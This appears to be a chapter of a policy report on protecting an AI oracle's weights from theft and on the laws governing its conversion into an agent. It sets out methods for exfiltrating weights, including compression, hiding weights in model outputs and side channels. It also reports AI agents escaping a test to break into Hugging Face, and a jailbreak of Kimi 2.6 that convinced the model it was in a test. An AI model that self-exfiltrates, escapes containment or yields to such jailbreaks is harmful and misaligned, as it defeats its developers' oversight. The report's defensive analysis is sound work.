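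| 20 | 33% | 6% |

Requiring two people to access the weights together helps much more when few people have access. If 100 do, it helps only modestly, because a spy can probably find two accomplices among them.

The rule also stops a hacker who has taken over one employee's account, provided the software doesn't let a single person skip the approval. A hacker who controlled several accounts could propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that other employees can see the change and block it.

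Screening staff makes it harder for attackers to recruit insiders. SL3 includes background checks on all staff, and extensive checks every six months on anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds a programme like the one the United States uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. Colleagues may notice more than formal checks reveal. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that an easy way to report concerns is worth having, though in most cases nobody had noticed anything.

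### Using the weights without reading them

Most employees who use a model don't need to see its weights. At SL3, they have to work through software that accepts only certain requests, such as a question, and returns only the model's output. The security team has to examine even functions that look harmless, since someone could, for example, copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time.

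Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights can instead use a machine that strictly limits how much data comes out, or work in a room with no outside connection, where nobody may bring in a device.

Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings don't meet these conditions, because they give the user every weight. Researchers may need this kind of access to check whether the Predictor has acquired hidden goals, so its developer would have to let them work in the isolated room or accept a greater risk of theft.

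### Encryption and isolation in hardware

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between computers, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate an answer. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. That part creates its own key, runs only code that auditors have checked, and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would find only encrypted data.

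RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. But in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for everyday use, and the versions available on AI chips did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the machine.

SL4 also requires the weights to be on separate hardware, which communicates with the outside through simple chips that can't run new programs. Engineers remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts. At SL5, the weights have to be either on a completely isolated network or in a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. Similar devices already protect the master keys that web browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites, but RAND knew of none built for AI models.

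A computer can leak information or be attacked even when it is disconnected from the internet. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains that a machine's electricity use, heat, sound and timing can reveal what it is calculating. In one well-known attack, a spy can work out an encryption key from a computer's electricity use, because multiplying two numbers takes a different amount of power from squaring one. Nevo also describes a $180 USB cable with hidden electronics that let an attacker control the computer wirelessly.

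He adds that the software and hardware used for machine learning are less secure than most. Nobody has independently checked much of the built-in software on AI chips, and popular training programs depend on a huge number of outside components. Confidential computing and isolation both rely on the hardware working as its maker claims, so weaknesses in it could undermine either one.

### Testing the defences

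RAND recommends that at SL3 a company pay an elite outside team to try to steal the weights. The team should receive the source code and an employee's login, since a real attacker might have both. At SL4, RAND also recommends running software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, and having people try to smuggle data out. If any of these attempts succeeds, the company learns of the gap before a thief finds it.

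A company also needs several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, they would get through two layers 9 per cent of the time, four layers 0.8 per cent of the time and eight layers less than 0.01 per cent of the time.

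These figures assume that nothing defeats several layers at once. If there were a 2 per cent chance that all eight layers relied on a chip with the same exploitable flaw, the risk of a break-in could not fall below 2 per cent, however many layers the company added. This is a reason to buy parts from different suppliers and to test the layers separately, as RAND advises.

### Limiting the data that leaves

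An intruder who gets past all of this still has to get the weights out. If the thief can't carry away a disk, the time this takes is

time = size of the weights ÷ amount of data the thief can send per day

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. The table shows how long a thief would need to transfer it out under different limits on outgoing data, if the thief could use the whole limit. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the files by a factor of 16, to 125 gigabytes.

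| Limit on outgoing data | Full model | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the model's size per year | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the model's size per year | 100 years | 6 years |

The last three limits come from RAND. It suggests the 1 per cent limit at SL3, for machines on which researchers run their own code. At SL4, the 5 per cent limit covers all network connections from the protected area combined and is enforced by hardware, such as cables that can't carry more data. The limit of 50 gigabytes per month is for an isolated network at SL5, and includes disks that people carry out by hand after several others have approved it. This is surprisingly generous for a 2-terabyte model, since it adds up to 30 per cent of the model in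 a year, though it would protect a much larger model better.

Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would do little good and seriously obstruct legitimate work. How much they obstruct depends partly on what the model is for. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, each about 4 kilobytes long. It would send out 400 gigabytes a day and use up a 5 per cent annual allowance in six hours. This service could not meet SL4 without a much looser limit.

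### Compressing a model to steal it

In a January 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues investigated how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need a version that works well immediately. A thief can accept much more damage and repair the model with further training after the theft. The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, retrained them, and tested them on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

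| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The paper claims 16-fold compression without reduced performance. Its evidence is the smaller model, which was compressed about 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per weight. The larger model lost more than nine points at only 7-fold compression. That may be partly because it received 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model.

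The researchers suspect that very large models are easier to compress. They shrank the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold while changing them surprisingly little, but did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. So a cautious defender can reasonably assume that weights can be compressed 16-fold, though nobody has shown that this works on a leading model. In 2024, RAND had already advised companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

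Repairing the stolen model might be cheap. Training a trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens would cost about $12,500, based on the formula for training compute and the prices assumed earlier.

A compressed oracle might lose more of its value than these test scores suggest. The researchers also measured how much probability each model gave to the words that came next in ordinary text. At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model gave them about a third less on average than the original, although its multiple-choice score had hardly fallen. A Predictor's customers want accurate probabilities, so a thief might have to compress the model less or spend more on repairs.

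### Hiding weights in a model's answers

If a company inspects its outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights in something that looks normal. Brown and colleagues considered an attacker who has broken into the servers of a popular AI service, opened many customer accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to those accounts. They estimate the time as

days needed = (size of the weights × compression ratio) ÷ (data per account per day × accounts × share that can hide weights)

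They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts, and answers in which hidden weights can make up as much as a tenth of the data. With the highest of these values, the formula gives the following times.

| What the service sends its users | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
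| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of data the service sends matters much more than compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound, so that only a little text needs to leave the machines that hold its weights.

A slower theft gives the defender more time to notice it. If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the thief each day, the figure used in the paper, the text-only theft of the compressed model succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true daily chance. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch, so the shortest times in the table are probably the least realistic.

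### Defences inside the weights

The same paper tests three changes to the weights. One, training the model so that its weights are harder to compress, made the compressed files only 3 to 10 per cent larger. At best, this would lengthen the theft from 12.5 days to less than 14.

Another defence is to rearrange the weights regularly in a way that leaves the answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found that a thief could undo much of this by converting every piece to a standard form. They recovered one part of a model this way, although recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They conclude that the defence is not enough on its own.

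The researchers are most enthusiastic about a watermark, a hidden pattern in each copy of the weights that records when and where the company made it. Adding it takes a tenth of a second. It survived a short period of fine-tuning without losing any information, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark could help a company find out which data centre the weights were stolen from, though it doesn't prevent theft. It also helps only if someone later gets hold of the stolen files, which is unlikely if a foreign government keeps them to itself.

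### Why an oracle may be easier to guard

A Predictor answers with a probability to three decimal places, which carries at most 10 bits. At that size, 100 million answers a day come to 125 megabytes, or about 46 gigabytes a year. That is less than half of the 100 gigabytes that RAND's 5 per cent limit allows for a 2-terabyte model. The chatbot in the earlier example sends 3,200 times as much data for the same number of answers.

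To benefit from this, the developer would have to send only bare numbers from the protected servers to a separate machine that deals with customers. An ordinary internet message contains far more than 10 bits of addresses and other technical data, where a thief might hide weights.

A Predictor's answers are also easier to check than a chatbot's. Brown and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Rinberg and others to verify a model's outputs to make it harder to hide data in them. Verifying a chatbot's outputs is complicated because the same question can produce many different replies. The Predictor should give the same answer each time, so its developer could repeat a random sample of questions on another machine and look for differences.

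Even a compressed copy of the weights, at 125 gigabytes, would take 100 billion answers to send out at 10 bits each. If the developer rechecked only one answer in a million, it would expect to recheck about 100,000 of the altered ones. The thief could change just the last digit to make the differences look like rounding errors, but would then need several times as many answers. But the second machine would need its own copy of the weights, which the developer would also have to protect.

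Training the Predictor may also be easier to isolate than training an agent. LawZero wants to train the Predictor on a fixed set of data, which the developer can bring into a closed building once. A company that trains agents runs thousands of practice environments, and some of its models learn by searching the web. Each outside connection gives an intruder another possible way to get the weights out.

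The advantage shrinks once customers build agents on the oracle. The planner in the section on scaffolds sends 7,000 queries for a 50-step task. A million such tasks a day would produce 7 billion answers, or nearly 9 gigabytes, and use up the 5 per cent annual allowance in less than two weeks. The developer could then either turn customers away or raise the limit, which would help thieves.

It shrinks further if the developer shows customers the text that the Explainer writes, because the answers then become as long as a chatbot's. Serving many customers also requires more servers, more staff to maintain them, and perhaps copies of the weights on customers' own premises, where an employee could steal a disk containing the weights however short the oracle's answers are.

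### Work towards SL5

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 data centres that only run finished models. The design includes data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. According to the report, organisations can build such centres now with proven technology.

This is a big change from RAND's statement in 2024 that SL5 was impossible, but it applies to a narrower problem. The centres would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency services and trials. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim still needs testing in practice. An oracle would suit such a centre better than an agent that needs to browse the web or install programs.

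Other researchers are working on a standard that would cover training too. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has more than 50 members from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and the security field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Task force members Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which has 43 requirements. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

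Thiergart and colleagues list several unsolved problems. They don't know whether anyone can protect long-distance connections between data centres from a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, companies would have to transport data physically, which might make it impossible to train one model at several distant sites. Chips that meet the requirements may also not be available in time.

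Lack of money is another obstacle. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says important defences against states remain underfunded, including protection against attacks that measure a chip's electricity use or timing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme in the United States to reach Security Level 5. Such proposals suggest that their backers don't expect companies to reach it alone.

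### How well protected developers are

Outsiders have little information about how well a particular company protects its weights. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), that most leading AI companies were completing SL2 and moving on to SL3. Her work brings her into contact with these companies, but this was a personal estimate, not an inspection finding. The companies may have made considerable progress since then.

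If she was right, most of them were not yet reliably protected against their own employees. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

More recently, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's own models escaped from a test, showed that one leading developer had overestimated how well it had isolated part of its network. OpenAI's weights may have had much stronger protection than the test, so the break-in doesn't show that anyone could have taken them.

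An independent inspector would first need to know what to check. RAND says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor rules for certification. A workshop programme from NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, shows that several groups were still working on standards in July 2026. It lists separate talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the task force's SL5 requirements and a framework from CAISI. NIST released its own draft analysis of AI data centres the same month. Until inspectors can use an agreed standard, two companies that both claim strong security may mean different things.

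IAPS recommends starting with a security standard based on current best practice and adding protection against attacks by states later. It argues that companies could then prove their security to customers, investors and insurers. An oracle's developer could also use the standard to help decide which hospitals and banks are secure enough to receive a copy.

### What security costs

Strict security slows research. At SL4, changes to important software must wait at least a day, many common tools are banned, and the security team can veto products and working arrangements. RAND would staff that team with about 100 people. At SL5, the company must leave a broken system offline if repairing it requires connecting an unapproved device.

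A developer in a race has to compare this delay with the risk of theft. Suppose it is eight months ahead of its rival, and strict security would slow its research by 20 per cent, shortening its lead by 2.4 months every year. If weaker security gave the rival a 25 per cent chance each year of stealing the model and catching up at once, the expected loss in the first year would be two months. A developer that cared only about its lead would choose the weaker security.

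The choice could easily change if the developer also counted the harm that criminals or hostile governments might do with a stolen model, but most of that harm falls on other people. The result also depends on figures nobody knows. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and cooperation the most. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

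An oracle's developer might accept the delay more easily once the model is finished, because customers can keep using the same Predictor for months. Only the staff working on the next version need flexible access to weights, but that version may be the one most worth stealing.

### Can a company keep out a leading state?

RAND's experts disagreed widely about how well security measures can protect model weights from theft. Some thought SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

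The record supports pessimism about protecting weights. Nevo points out that Iran's secret nuclear programme and most American national security agencies have failed to prevent break-ins. He also says that Chinese rules require researchers to report newly discovered software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers, so China may know of dozens or hundreds of flaws that nobody else has repaired. According to earlier RAND research, about five years typically pass between a hacker discovering such a flaw and someone else finding it. Two layers of software probably won't protect a company from an attacker that can exploit this many unknown flaws.

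But most of these break-ins targeted files that are easier to get out than a model's weights. An email or a design document is small, and a government agency has to let thousands of people read and exchange such files. Nobody has to read the weights of a finished model, and the developer can keep them behind a connection that carries only short answers. A spy who gets inside must then get a very large file out through that connection. This doesn't protect the developer's know-how, though. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes, someone can pass on some valuable methods in a brief conversation.

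A developer can also benefit from delaying a theft that it can't prevent. In the earlier example of an oracle eight months ahead of anything on the market, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need less than two weeks to extract a compressed copy and would gain nearly the whole lead. With RAND's 5 per cent limit, the theft would take 15 months, and by then the thief could probably download an open-weight model that was as good.

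Nevo doubts that this kind of obsolescence reduces the danger much if the model can do something terrible, because a criminal can still misuse an old model after better ones exist. Delay would then help only if defenders used the extra months to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the stolen oracle could find.

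## Laws and company policies on conversion and theft

Security can delay the theft of an oracle. Developers decide who may use the model and what users may build from it through the access they offer and the contracts they write. Governments can also set limits by law.

### Controlling access to the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells only answers can check every question and close any account that misuses the model. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, as CBS News explains.

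A developer can also widen access in stages. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that makers of general-purpose AI can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It suggests starting with vetted users, admitting more as the developer learns how people use the model, and not releasing the weights at first. An oracle's first users might be research groups whose staff read every answer.

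The terms of use could forbid customers from connecting the oracle to software that acts without a person's approval. This would be hard to enforce because the developer sees the questions but not what customers do with the answers. A limit on questions would at least slow an automated planner. If each account could ask 1,000 questions a day, the planner that needs 7,000 for a 50-step task would take a week. But a planner that looks only one step ahead needs 1,000 and could finish in a day, and a customer can open several accounts. Hospitals that used the oracle as a guardrail would also need a much higher limit.

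Some customers may ask the developer to fine-tune the oracle on their data. Screening the data for harmful material would not catch an attempt to train an agent, because records of someone repairing software or booking flights are harmless. If the developer rejected data that contain commands, a customer could rewrite each record as a forecasting question, such as whether opening a certain file would help to repair a program, and attach the answer. The rewritten records would look like ordinary forecasting data but would still make the oracle a better planner. A developer that refuses all fine-tuning requests avoids the problem but loses customers who need a specialised oracle.

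### Tests that include conversion

Before releasing an oracle, a developer needs to know what other people could turn it into. The EU code asks companies to fine-tune the model and adapt scaffolds and tools when they test it for serious risks. Their evaluators have to be at least as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They also have to test the model as customers are likely to use it, including with scaffolds like theirs.

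The company must then explain to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. For an oracle, one obvious condition is being converted into an agent.

A thorough test would include retraining the oracle as an agent, much as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. The code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Training on the scale of Olmo 3's reasoning stage would take about 27 days on 150 chips, which is nearly all of that time. A large company could use more chips, but an outside evaluator might not have them.

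These commitments cover only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10²⁴, so an oracle of that size would not automatically qualify. The Commission can still designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### The EU's one-third threshold

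Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a "provider", with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning the example oracle on 5,000 trajectories takes only 1/150,000 as much computing as its pretraining.

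Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set a fixed limit for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The table compares the two training examples with the limits that would apply to the 70-billion-parameter oracle, assuming it has no systemic risk.

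| Training | Operations | Compared with a third of pretraining | Compared with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trajectories | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 800 |
| Reinforcement learning (example) | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1 to 780 | 1 to 12 |

At the prices assumed earlier, a company could spend about $4.4 million on computing to retrain this oracle before it reached the one-third threshold.

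The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties, according to its *General FAQ*. This is sensible for a shop that teaches a chatbot the names of its products. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, because a little training could change it a great deal, for example by turning an oracle into an agent.

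The Commission says that even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the changes it made and the new data it used. This would record a conversion but not prevent it.

A regulator might still argue that a conversion that uses little compute makes the modifier a provider. According to Slaughter and May, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission seems unlikely to make this argument, because it describes cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional and uses the one-third figure to identify them.

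Someone who builds a scaffold does no training, so they can never reach the threshold. The threshold also does not apply to an oracle's original developer. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any further training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer's existing duties continue, including keeping its documentation up to date.

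A pure Predictor might not count as a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's usual test, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A Predictor that returns only a number generates none of these, although the Explainer that works with it writes text. The test allows exceptions, and the Commission might include the Predictor because it can answer questions on almost any subject.

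### Does any law restrict conversion?

Bengio and colleagues called in 2025 for laws and treaties to guard against people converting their Scientist AI into an agent. As of November 2026, no law appears to forbid this or require permission for it. Ordinary laws still apply to what the agent does, so an operator whose agent breaks into a bank's computers can go to prison.

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. All three apply to "frontier developers", who train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 16 times as many as the example oracle needed, and would cost roughly $200 million at the prices assumed earlier. Only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes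 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in those states can use their models.

The laws place no duties on most people who would convert someone else's oracle into an agent. In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

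Under the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, a frontier developer that converts its own oracle into an agent must publish a report before offering it to customers if the new version is "substantially modified". The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer decides for itself how much change is substantial, but it must publish its criteria. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer that meets these disclosure requirements may still build the agent.

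Under these laws, a developer can't always blame a disaster on a customer's scaffold. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An oracle whose forecasts were used to choose each step of a cyberattack would almost certainly have contributed materially.

A treaty against conversion would need a way to check that countries complied. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but the small fine-tuning run needs only 29 chip-hours, which one eight-chip server can supply in less than four hours. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding agents working on a large scale, because completing 1,000 tasks a day took about 810 chips in the earlier example. So a treaty might limit how widely a government could use a converted oracle, but it probably couldn't prevent the conversion.

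### Legal duties to protect weights

The law covers theft in more detail than conversion. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the code of practice describes one way to do this. A company that follows the code must first specify which attackers it intends to withstand, including at least outside criminals and insiders. It must then keep a register of every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, check employees' backgrounds and review at least every six months who has access. It must also limit the output of software that can read the weights, and isolate models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems.

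Much of this resembles RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The code does not expressly require protection against leading states. A company may replace any of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and the AI Act caps them at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

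The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. It's unclear how this would apply to an oracle that forecasts better than any such model but can't use a computer. If officials treated the missing skills as most important, they could exempt an oracle that was well worth stealing.

The American laws require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the laws don't prescribe particular measures. The table gives the main differences between the California text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence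 Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Framework required from | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the companies these laws mainly concern earn far more.

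A company could satisfy California's law with a framework that promised fairly weak security, as long as it kept the promise and described it honestly. Publishing the framework puts some pressure on the company to do better, since customers and journalists can compare companies. But the company may remove details that would help an attacker, and outsiders often need those details to judge its security.

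Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. Under the bill as the General Assembly published it before the governor signed it, the auditor can see the unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, and the company must publish a summary. The audit should reveal if a company ignores its own framework, but not if the framework's promises are too weak, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, which sets no minimum level of security.

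LawZero would probably not be subject to these framework duties even if it trained a very large Predictor, since a nonprofit is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. It would still have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied an oracle and used it quietly for military planning, the developer would not have to report it under these provisions. If a criminal used a stolen copy to hurt people, the developer might not learn for months that its model was involved. The reports will therefore show little about how often theft happens.

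An earlier, stricter version of New York's act, on the State Senate site, counted theft or escape of the weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The amended act dropped this rule. It also reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

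According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the earlier bill would also have treated a copy distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This clause is gone as well, but many copiers would have stayed below the limit anyway. Training a 70-billion-parameter student model on the 16 billion tokens of answers in the earlier example would cost about $14,000 in computing.

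### What the companies have promised

Before these laws required it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous. When tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company is supposed to have the protection for that level in place.

Anthropic began applying a standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not leading states or the most sophisticated insiders. It includes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure RAND recommends.

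OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires strong security before the company releases a model it rates "High" for a given danger. It also requires OpenAI to protect "Critical" models while developing them. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could help considerably with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams.

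Each company allows itself to do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

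The companies have a reasonable argument for attaching these conditions to a pause in development, since a careful developer that stops while the others continue may fall behind without making anyone safer. The conditions are harder to defend for the security of weights, because protecting a dangerous model from theft keeps it out of criminals' hands even if competitors are careless.

Such promises would also work poorly for an oracle if the company tested only the finished product. An oracle can't automate the work of a research team, so it wouldn't need SL4 under Google DeepMind's test. A thief could then steal the less protected oracle and turn it into an agent that would have needed SL4. To prevent this, the company would have to base its security level on what the oracle could do after conversion.

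### Punishing theft and controlling exports

In the United States, stealing a model's weights can be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, which protects trade secrets only if their owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. The act treats theft for a foreign government more severely than theft for a company, but it can be hard to prove that a theft was for a government, and the judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions for that reason.

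Prosecutors can deter employees, who have careers to lose and live within reach of the courts, but they can do much less about a foreign intelligence officer.

The US government also tried to control lawful transfers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to most countries. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

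A thief wouldn't have applied for a licence, but the rule could still have reduced the number of places a copy could be stolen from, because a developer would have needed permission to install one in, for example, a foreign hospital. The example oracle, however, would have been too small for the rule to cover.

Export controls on chips could make it harder for a foreign thief to run many copies of a stolen oracle. But in January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its review of some advanced chip exports to Chinese commercial buyers. Chinese companies also rent American chips through foreign cloud services and train models at data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Just Security.

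### Measures against distillation

The American government's public response to distillation in 2026 included a White House memorandum in April and the security agencies' advisory in September. An advisory can help companies recognise copiers, but it carries no penalties for copying. The October 2026 sanctions on Chinese entities with ties to Ding concerned stolen documents, not distillation.

Just Security proposes three stages of pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. First, the Commerce Department would put them on its Entity List, so supplying them with American technology would require a licence, which the government would refuse by default. If the copying continued, the president would declare a national emergency over it, ban American cloud companies from renting the three companies computers for training, and allow sanctions on the individuals and resellers involved. The last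 stage would freeze the companies' American assets and bar them from doing business with Americans. At each stage, the government would tell the companies how to get the measures lifted.

The first step would need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company had acted against American security or foreign policy interests, which is much easier to show than guilt in a criminal trial. But companies on the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions. A rule that would have extended the restrictions to those subsidiaries was suspended until November 2026 under a trade truce with China. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, which American industry depends on.

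In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. Such a law would settle some of the doubt about whether a model's answers are trade secrets. It would also let companies decide through their terms of service what counts as a crime, so legislators would have to protect researchers who collect a model's answers to study its faults.

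Prosecutors may also be able to charge copiers who used false credentials under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Just Security considers this law a closer fit than trade-secret law but notes that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce.

Sanctions are most useful against a large company that needs American chips, customers or investors. They would do little to deter a small group that distilled an oracle anonymously, and they come too late to control a copy that its maker has already published.

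### The dispute over open weights

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, and governments disagree with one another and with companies about whether to discourage this. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged that such models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools as capable as their attackers'.

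Hugging Face's experience in the same month supports the last point. When the company investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it. An open-weight model had no such restriction.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he disagreed with the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought it at least as likely that "the opposite will be true".

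CBS News reported that researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, spent a week getting around the restrictions of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6. After they convinced the model that it was running in a test environment, it produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard didn't report whether the instructions would have worked. Closed models are also vulnerable to such tricks, so the test doesn't show that open models are easier to fool. But unlike the developer of a closed model, Moonshot can't see or stop what people do with copies they run on their own computers.

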